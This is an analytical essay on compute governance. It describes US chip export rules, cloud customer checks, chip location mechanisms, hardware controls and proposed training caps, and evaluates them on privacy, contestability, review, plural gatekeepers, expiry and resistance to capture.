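# Judging compute governance by more than privacy: contestability, review, plural gatekeepers, expiry and capture

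## What compute governance controls, and the regimes to be judged

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware that supplies its processing power, or "compute". Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre, so whoever controls the supply of those chips, or the conditions under which they run, has some say over who can build such a model. A government can count compute, license its sale, withhold it, or make its owners report on it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and researchers and legislators have since proposed many other arrangements, from identity checks at cloud companies to a treaty that would cap the size of every training run worldwide.

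Advocates often present compute governance as a middle path between leaving developers to themselves and mass surveillance of everyone who writes or uses software, because it monitors large clusters of chips rather than individuals. This argument concerns only privacy, and a person might want other things from such a regime. Without spying on anyone, an agency could still refuse a company chips without giving reasons, allowing an appeal or setting a time limit.

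### Why compute can be governed

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, along with five guardrails, one of which is privacy protection. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of companies supply it. Data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, are much harder to govern in this way because they are information, which anyone can easily copy and a seller cannot take back.

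Compute is detectable because it is bulky. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips in one building or a few connected ones. Such a building needs a grid connection on the scale of a town's and a matching amount of cooling, so utilities know about it, and it is visible in satellite images. Governments can also require data centres to disclose information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

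Excludability is a matter of degree. Because a chip is a physical object, a seller can keep it from a buyer by declining to ship it, but other chips may still get through. A congressman told reporters that he heard Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concede under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). A company that cannot buy a chip may also be able to rent one in another country, a gap the newest US rule tries to close.

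Regimes measure the quantity of compute in one of two units. The first measures hardware speed. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The second unit, usually written FLOP, counts the operations in a whole training run. As a rule of thumb, this is six times the number of the model's parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

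Rules written in the two units apply to different people. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a fairly typical rate, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take under six weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in one proposed treaty, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the trigger in one US bill. Neither unit measures danger directly, and each year better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations.

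### Who can refuse whom

Four kinds of company stand between a chip factory's empty floor and a trained model, and each can turn the next one away.

The chain starts with tools. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on a chip, and Tokyo Electron in Japan makes other equipment that factories need. A toolmaker can refuse to sell to a chip factory or to service machines the factory already owns, though refusing service takes effect slowly. The Dutch and Japanese governments license these exports themselves, and the Match Act, one of several chip bills in the US Congress, would press allies to restrict both the sale and the maintenance of tools bound for China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

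The next point of control is fabrication, where TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. A fabricator can refuse to make a designer's chips, and US rules increasingly require it to. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, added checks for fabricators and chip packagers in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A fabricator must presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips, which face the strictest licensing, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status or the fabricator can rebut the presumption by one of a few set routes. In November 2026 BIS closed two of those routes for designers from a long list of countries, as the National Law Review (2026) explains. It also required a licence for data-centre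 chips from any designer without either status, wherever the chips are going. Only designers from Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, where it says chip designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

Chip designers, especially Nvidia, can refuse to sell finished chips to cloud companies, server makers and national AI projects. Sometimes they set their own terms. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to run its location-tracking technology, The Standard reports. More often the government decides who may buy, and it can allow sales as well as block them. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the government of the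 United Arab Emirates and a set of approved companies from licence requirements for AI chips. The companies include the Emirati firm G42 and the local operations of Amazon and xAI.

At the end of the chain, cloud companies rent out the chips and can refuse customers. Their control is the most flexible because they can cut a customer off in the middle of a job, whereas a chip seller loses most of its control after shipping the chips. At every stage of the chain, a private company does the refusing, often because a government has told it to.

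### US export licensing

Seven regimes cover most of what people mean by compute governance, but only US export licensing is in force. BIS runs it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It covers chips above set performance levels, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Exporters must apply to BIS for a licence to send these to a controlled destination. BIS may refuse based on some combination of where the chips are going, who will own them and what the owner will do with them. BIS can also restrict exports to a specific company by placing it on the Entity List, as it did with the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in November 2026.

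The law gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over chip exports, which it can block or allow without a vote in Congress, as The Standard notes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Yet by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then.

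For some years the regime had a gap for rented compute. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but BIS did not expressly extend that phrase to renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading chip importers, and Chinese companies rented time in new data centres there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The companies had some reason to think this was lawful, because BIS had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice.

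The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. Its central provision is a worldwide control on how data centres use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. The countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Splitting the capacity across sites does not avoid the licence requirement, because "linked data centers" that pool their computing over a network count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting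 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 H100s for a site in Norway and plans to rent 500 of them to a developer from Shanghai. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so this control does not apply. Two years later the developer wants 800 chips, or about 12.6 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The Norwegian company itself now needs authorisation from BIS for chips it already owns and has installed, because the control also covers later changes in how the chips are used.

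The rule makes the supplier do much of the investigating. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the supplier has the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement, while the National Law Review describes a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The control also covers a customer from an unlisted country who trains models on behalf of a company from a listed one. BIS decides licence applications case by case, and it can impose the requirement on a particular shipment by informing the supplier that the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users, is exempt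 once the party relying on the exemption has filed a report.

Data centres that already rented out more than the threshold to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because the wording is "obtain" rather than "apply for", an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS answers slowly.

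A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.) The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. In judging applications, BIS weighs national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, so a company in Jakarta may be refused a licence because of its government's conduct. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports each month on the parties, the products, their TPP and quantity, and the final destination.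 The exemption does not cover the control on data-centre use, so a US cloud company could fill a site in Malaysia with advanced chips without a licence but would still need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to a Chinese developer.

It is unusually hard to say who decided on the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government. The firm also doubts the rule's legal basis, because BIS had earlier lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new statute to regulate rentals at all. BIS relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment before issuing the rule, according to Johnson's *Commerce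 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and is instead taking comments until 19 January 2027.

BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals, such as when a company from a listed country used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has told companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable", which seems fair given the earlier advice. The new rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

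### Checks on customers and on chips

Customer checks by cloud providers would regulate compute rental directly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows the idea from banking, where banks must identify clients before opening accounts. Under the scheme, cloud providers would verify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time. Providers could suspend a customer's access at any point, which Egan and Heim count as an advantage over chip sales. In January 2024 the Commerce Department, through BIS, proposed a version for foreign customers only. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify these customers' identities and report training runs that could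 produce a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions. A refusal could therefore come from a provider that fails to verify a customer or from the Secretary.

The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on training runs, but not the older order behind the identity checks. Part of the idea has since returned in the November 2026 rule, which makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centres who their customers are.

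The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips after export. Within one year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require every covered chip that is exported to carry, or come with, a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. So would location checks by "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge is at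 most 1,500 kilometres from the server. That is enough to tell Frankfurt from Shenzhen, but a server in Singapore would need a much quicker reply to rule out a neighbouring country.

If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the bill would require a report to BIS. The passages that Rehman quotes do not provide for switching the chip off. Access could be denied only indirectly, if BIS used the report to refuse the same buyer's next shipment, or at the border, where a chip without a mechanism could not lawfully leave. The bill also orders a study of stronger mechanisms, due two years after enactment, and gives the Secretary up to two more years to require them. Nvidia has acted before any mandate. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet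 Intelligence to detect smuggling.

For now, the Act's passage depends on the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed eight days earlier to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 1 December members were still circulating revised chip language for the final text, drawn from the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act among others, Lau and colleagues report. The two chambers had not published an agreed text in the first days of December, so the chip provisions were still undecided. The Speaker and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions, and the Senate majority leader called new limits highly probable. Such support does not guarantee passage. A year earlier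 the Gain AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority, was dropped from the final defence bill, according to The Business Times. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Controls inside the chip

Programmable controls would govern what a chip may compute, whereas location checks show where it is. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and two companion reports. A second processor beside the AI chip would monitor how the chip is used and check that use against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The rules might cap the compute in a training run or require a model to pass a safety evaluation before it runs at scale. The design is called "flexible" because the rules can be updated. The processor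 would automatically block a computation that breaks them, with no official reviewing the case. The design leaves open who writes the rules, which could be a regulator, a group of states or the parties to a contract. It remains a research proposal, and its nearest opening in US law would probably be the Chip Security Act's study of stronger mechanisms.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a blunter control in his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). Industrial-scale AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a trusted component that stops them from running unless it receives fresh signatures every week from three major international bodies. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the chips by doing nothing. The same signatures would authorise every device, so the bodies could not cut off one company's chips without cutting off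 everyone's. Buterin wanted the ability to cut available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, and said he would turn to it only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. No government has adopted the proposal, and Buterin did not draft it as law.

### Caps and licences on training

A treaty could cap training runs themselves. In 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, published a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever the developer is and whatever the model is for, and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates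 put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the ceiling. Clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to move into facilities that the coalition can inspect, a threshold nearly fifty times lower than the 12 million TPP of the November rule. A technical body of the coalition would oversee verification. No state has signed or tabled the draft.

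Domestic licensing would give a similar decision to one national agency. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that serves as a template for legislators and has no legal force. Under it, a new federal administration would sort AI systems into tiers of concern and require a permit to train or deploy those in the upper tiers. An applicant who could not satisfy the agency on safety would get no permit. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine those who deploy such a system without complying at least $1 million a day. The bill withholds permission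 to deploy, so a developer could train first and face the department later, although people often group it with training licences.

### The seven regimes side by side

| Regime | What it controls | Who decides | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Exports of advanced chips and, since November 2026, large-scale rental to companies from listed countries | BIS, with other departments involved | In force; the remote-access rule is an interim final rule open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
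| Customer checks by cloud providers | Rental of large amounts of compute | Cloud providers, under thresholds and bans set by the US government | Proposed rule of January 2024; no final rule appears to have followed |
| Chip Security Act | Location of exported chips | The Secretary of Commerce, who chooses the mechanism; BIS receives the reports | Bill passed by a House committee; under negotiation for the defence bill |
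| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | What a chip may compute | Whoever has authority to update the rules; the chip applies them | Research proposal |
| Buterin's pause switch | Whether industrial-scale AI chips run at all | Three international bodies, each able to stop all of them | Proposal in an essay |
| Treaty cap on training | Size of training runs; location of clusters above 16 H100s | A coalition led by the United States and China | Draft by a non-profit; no signatories |
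| Domestic licences | Training and deployment (model bill); deployment only (Hawley-Blumenthal) | A new federal administration; the Department of Energy | Model bill without legal force; Senate bill introduced in September 2025 |

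## What a privacy test settles and what it leaves open

Under the privacy test, a compute regime is acceptable if it does not involve monitoring individuals or reading their computations. This test has at least three versions. A regime passes the identification version if it never reveals to officials which individuals bought, rented or used compute, though it may reveal the names of companies. It passes the workload version if neither officials nor anyone working for them reads the code, data, models or outputs on the chips. It passes the minimisation version, which protects companies as well as people, if officials may collect only what they need to tell whether an operator is following the rules.

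A regime can pass one version of the privacy test and fail another. A cloud company that checks its customers' passports but never looks at what they run passes the workload version and fails the identification version. A device that copied every model to a regulator under a random serial number would do the opposite.

The workload version protects less than it seems to, because an outside observer can often work out what a cluster is doing. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers trained on data from a research cluster at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used signals such as power consumption and network traffic, without inspecting anyone's code. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, so the 95% figure applies only to customers who don't.

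Minimisation has a different weakness, because the information officials "need" depends on the rule they are enforcing. An inspector enforcing a cap on training runs needs a count of operations, while one enforcing a limit on rentals by companies with Chinese parents needs to know who owns each large customer, so collecting that ownership information passes the test. Minimisation can therefore show that officials are collecting too much for a given rule, but it gives no ground for objecting to the rule itself.

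### The case for the test

The fullest argument that compute governance can respect privacy comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. They concede that monitoring computing could expose private matters, because people now use it in almost every part of life, and that reports from cloud companies could leak trade secrets. Their main answer is that a regime can cover only a small share of chips, because frontier training needs specialised data-centre chips that consumers do not own. They estimated that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips (those made at 7 nanometres or finer) and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

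Those figures are four years old, and the share has probably grown. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, Nvidia's data-centre revenue nearly quadrupled in one year around the time the paper came out. Even if the share had grown tenfold, nearly all phones, laptops and games consoles would remain outside the rules.

Customer checks can be narrow too. Sastry and colleagues suggest applying them only to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud compute, using information that providers already hold, such as chip hours, chip types and how the chips are networked. Their example is the US executive order of October 2023, whose checks targeted foreign customers renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They estimate that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, which no individual, university lab or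 start-up would pay. That minimum could be higher, because the inputs in their footnote give about $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4's, and at the same prices 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $500 million.

How reassuring this is depends on where a regime sets its threshold. At the paper's price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the 750 H100s in the November 2026 rule would rent for about $3 million a month, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Sixteen H100s, the limit in the draft treaty, would rent for about $65,000 a month, which many university departments could afford. The November rule also "looks through the direct customer" to those further down the line, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it. The check that Sastry and colleagues defended in 2024 was therefore much narrower than the one now in force.

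Better hardware might let regulators collect much less information. Sastry and colleagues hope that a regulator could one day learn only a single bit from a chip, showing whether a computation complied with the rules. There is a precedent in arms control, where "information barriers" let inspectors confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without learning how it works.

Nobody has built a chip that can do this reliably against a determined owner. Ansari compares three designs for the metering that such a report would need:

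- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single barrier would protect them all from tampering.
- The separate processor of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would be easier to protect. It would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
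- Engineers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest route and the weakest, because the makers designed those counters for debugging and left them open to firmware.

Ansari cites an estimate that the work would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had the feature. A programme that began today would finish in the early 2030s at the earliest.

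Sastry and colleagues treat privacy as one of five guardrails. The other four are to exclude small-scale and non-AI compute, to use compute controls only where penalties after the event would come too late, to revisit the controlled technologies periodically, and to give every control substantive and procedural safeguards. The safeguards they list are public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors general and judicial review. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such controls would restrain, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in their summary, call readers' suspicion of bias for this reason "healthy".

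In one place, though, Sastry and colleagues link privacy to power, writing that single-bit reporting could reduce the use of compute governance for "surveillance (and therefore concentration of power)". If that inference holds generally, a regime that cannot spy is also less able to dominate, and the privacy test provides much of the protection expected from the other safeguards.

### A regime that knows nothing

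Imagine an agency with a numbered switch for every large cluster in the country. It knows only the numbers, not who owns the clusters or where they are. It receives no reports from the chips and cannot read any computation. The law lets it turn off any cluster for as long as it likes without giving a reason.

A group of hospitals is five weeks into a six-week training run when its machines stop. The hospitals cannot find out whether they broke a rule, whether anyone will reconsider, or when the machines will start again. The compute governance regime that allows this still passes every version of the privacy test, and it does nearly as well as possible on data minimisation.

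The argument against treating the test as sufficient has four steps:

1. A privacy test limits what a gatekeeper may learn.
2. An arbitrary denial does its harm through what the gatekeeper may do. The hospitals lose five weeks of work whether or not the agency knows that they are hospitals.
3. A limit on what a gatekeeper may learn does not by itself limit what it may do.
4. So a regime can pass the privacy test and still leave people exposed to arbitrary denial.

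The first step follows from the definition of the test. The second needs a qualification, because an official who knows whose cluster it is can use the switch to punish an enemy. But preventing this additional harm would not undo the hospitals' loss of five weeks.

Most disagreement will be about the third step. Suppose the agency also receives the single bit for each cluster, and the hospitals' bit reads "complied". The agency can still turn off their cluster. The bit protects the hospitals only if a separate law forbids the agency to stop a compliant cluster and another body can enforce that law. Single-bit reporting would make such a law easier to apply, because the agency could no longer say that it needs to look inside the cluster to be sure it complied.

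Defenders of the test can reasonably reply that a gatekeeper who cannot tell whose cluster is whose cannot single anyone out. An official who wants to ruin a competitor or silence a critic must first find the right cluster, and the imaginary agency can only pick numbers at random. Most people who fear a compute regulator probably fear favouritism and revenge, and a truly blind gatekeeper would struggle to practise either. If Sastry and colleagues meant this by "therefore", they had a point.

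The reply works best where a rule treats all devices alike. Nobody could use Buterin's all-or-nothing pause switch to cut off just one company's compute. A pause would also affect the gatekeepers' friends, which gives them some reason to hesitate. A flat cap on training runs offers similar protection if it applies to everyone in practice.

A privacy test has limits. A rule that stops everybody for a year may be just as arbitrary as one that stops a single company, and those affected would have no more right to an explanation. A uniform cap can also fall on only a few firms. Only a handful of companies can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations, and anyone drafting a cap at that level knows from the newspapers which they are. A regime that collects no data itself may still fail to protect privacy, because an official could match numbered clusters to their owners using electricity records or satellite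 pictures. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect even undeclared data centres by their heat.

The reply fails altogether where officials license by name or nationality. Suppose two companies each rent 800 H100s from the same data centre in Norway to train the same model on the same data. One has its headquarters in Oslo and the other has a parent in Shanghai. Under the November rule, the data centre needs a licence to serve the second company but not the first, and BIS can draw that distinction without seeing any code. The rule also gives operators a reason to sort their machines by customers' nationality, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the compute that serves customers from the listed countries.

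BIS is not blind in this case, since it has to learn who the parent company is, and this shows how little blindness is possible in practice. A gatekeeper that discriminates by ownership needs to know very little else, so it can refuse particular companies without monitoring workloads or most individuals. Advocates who say that compute governance monitors clusters and not people are often defending this kind of regime.

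The distinction by nationality may well be justified. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that large-scale access could help hostile states develop weapons, spy and disrupt computer networks. A company in Shanghai might answer that it makes translation software and that BIS has no evidence against it. To settle the matter, someone would have to hear both sides, examine the evidence and have the power to rule against BIS. Whether BIS can read the company's code does not affect which side is right.

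### From arbitrary power to five criteria

The hospitals' position is an example of what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is dominated, and to that extent unfree, when someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who may live much as he pleases, but only while the master remains kind. Pettit considers power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of those it affects. On this view, the imaginary agency wrongs cluster owners even before it interferes, because they must plan their work around its goodwill.

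Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the more traditional idea of liberty as the absence of interference, dispute this. They think a power matters to freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it, so if the master is kind and will stay so, the slave has lost less freedom than Pettit supposes. Pettit would object to a compute rule that lets officials refuse chips without giving reasons, even if the officials were reasonable. Carter and Kramer would also want to know how the officials behave.

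Part of Pettit's remedy is contestation, a real opportunity for people subject to a power to challenge what its holder does. The first of the five criteria, contestability, comes from this idea. It means that those affected can learn of a rule or a pending decision, get reasons for it, and object while it can still change.

Review of denials is a separate criterion, and Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) helps show why. It traces the word "accountability" to medieval bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to report what they owned, and royal agents recorded it in the Domesday Books. A national register of AI chips would be accountability in this old sense. In the modern sense, the authorities must instead answer to the public.

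Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens distinguishes this from transparency and participation, which are often called accountability. An agency that publishes statistics is transparent, but no one in particular has to examine them. An agency that consults companies before it writes a rule allows participation, but nobody judges what the agency then does. A regime might therefore consult widely and still offer no recourse to a company that has already lost its chips, or it might hear appeals against rules that it drew up in secret.

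Bovens would accept an ombudsman who cannot overturn a decision, since such bodies can be very effective in getting redress through publicity. The review criterion here is stricter and requires an independent body that can reverse a denial, because a company whose cluster is shut down needs its compute back, and a critical report may not achieve that in time.

Review comes after the event. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) distinguishes it from checks and balances, which prevent abuse by requiring bodies with different interests to agree before anyone can act. Under the US constitution, the president's veto is a check, while Congress's power to impeach is a means of accountability. The corresponding criterion for compute is plurality of gatekeepers, meaning whether the regime divides the power to grant or refuse compute among independent bodies.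 It matters most where a later appeal cannot undo the damage done by a denial, for example when a developer loses its chips for a year while its competitors keep theirs.

Grant and Keohane also ask who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. Under what they call the delegation model, the people who entrusted them with power have that right, while under the participation model, the people affected by their decisions do. They think this difference explains why the World Bank and its critics talk past each other. The Bank answers to the states that empowered it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people who live with the results. BIS is in much the same position. It answers to the president and Congress, who gave it its powers, but many of those it affects are abroad, such as a data-centre owner in Malaysia who can lose access to chips but has no vote in American elections.

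In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued that much regulation now crosses borders, through international organisations, private bodies, and national agencies whose decisions affect foreigners. They argued that such regulation should follow principles familiar from domestic administrative law: transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. Their account supports letting everyone a regime can refuse contest the decision and have it reviewed, wherever they live. Governments are likely to resist this when the applicant comes from a country they regard as an adversary.

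The case for expiry is more of an inference. On the delegation model, power is legitimate only while it serves the purposes for which it was granted. An elected official faces voters on a fixed date, but an agency's power over chips continues until someone gathers enough votes to end it. A sunset provision shifts the burden to supporters, who must periodically show that the purpose still holds. Expiry matters more for compute than for most things because a threshold that covers only the largest developers one year may cover ordinary businesses a few years later.

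The need for resistance to capture comes from the same idea of power held in trust. An agency may act within its legal authority and still betray its purpose. For example, it might refuse chips to a newcomer because an established firm asked it to. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warn in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that companies may try to capture compute regulators, and that officials may see "increased opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behavior". Appeals and expiry dates help, but a captured agency can still give plausible reasons for its decisions and win its renewals, so it is worth asking separately what stops a firm or an officeholder from steering the regime.

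These criteria assume that some compute control might be legitimate. A regime that meets all five will not satisfy critics who think no institution should hold such power.

### How the scoring works

Each regime receives a score on privacy and on each of the five further criteria, with 2 for meeting the criterion, 1 for partly meeting it, and 0 for not meeting it. If a proposal is too undeveloped to judge on a criterion, the entry is "unspecified", because a 0 would give a research design that does not yet mention appeals the same score as a statute that rules them out.

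The scores are based on each regime's text because the text determines what a gatekeeper is entitled to do. This approach is closer to Pettit's view than to his critics'. Most of the seven regimes also have no record of practice to judge. Notes mark where practice departs from the text.

For privacy, a regime scores 2 if it satisfies all three versions of the test, 1 if it satisfies one or two, and 0 if it satisfies none. A version doesn't count as satisfied if the regime's text lets someone decide later whether to satisfy it.

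US export licensing scores 1. BIS does not read workloads, and it learns what chips are used for mainly when a company claims the exemption for recommender systems. But the ownership checks can extend to individuals, and suppliers must keep records of those checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS describes the required checks as "robust", so suppliers can tell that cursory checks are not enough, but not at what point checks become excessive.

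Customer checks by cloud providers also score 1. They are designed to identify customers, so they fail the identification version of the privacy test. Ansari describes them as covering a customer's owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt small customers, and providers could count chip hours without seeing data or code. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal was much broader because its identity checks had no minimum amount. A student in Nairobi renting one small server from a US provider would have had to prove who she was. The proposal passes only the workload version of the test.

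Location checks under the Chip Security Act would reveal where a chip is, but not who uses it or what it computes. How well the bill minimises data collection depends on the mechanism the Secretary of Commerce chooses. A ping reveals little beyond a rough distance, but inspectors auditing a buyer's site may see much more, so the bill scores 1 on minimisation.

The treaty cap scores 0. To tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, inspectors would have to know what is running on every cluster above 16 H100s, and a cluster that size could belong to a small laboratory or a wealthy enthusiast. The score may be a little harsh, because the treaty could satisfy the workload version and score 1 if inspectors only counted operations, but the metering hardware for that does not exist yet.

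Domestic licences score 1 for a different reason from the export rules. The licences apply to a small number of developers and do not identify anyone who uses a model. But an agency cannot judge whether a system is safe without examining it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy ask for a developer's code, training data and model weights, and the training data may contain personal information.

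Buterin's pause switch and the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees both score 2, which is full marks. The pause switch sends permission out to the chips and needs nothing back. The hardware guarantees monitor every instruction and data transfer but need not pass anything on to an official. That remains true only while the rules stay as the designers intend, since whoever can update them could presumably demand fuller reports. These are also the two regimes in which chips stop before any official has heard from the owner, so the hospitals could lose their training run under either one.

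| Regime | Identifies no individuals | Reads no workloads | Collects only what compliance needs | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | No; owners can be individuals | Yes | Unclear; no evident upper limit on checks | 1 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | No | Yes | Depends on the threshold; the 2024 US proposal had none for identity checks | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | Yes | Yes | Depends on the mechanism | 1 |
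| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Yes | Yes; the chip checks itself | Yes, unless an update demands more | 2 |
| Buterin's pause switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Treaty cap on training | No; covers owners of small clusters | No | Unclear | 0 |
| Domestic licences | Yes | No | Unclear | 1 |

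## Contestability, or who can object and when

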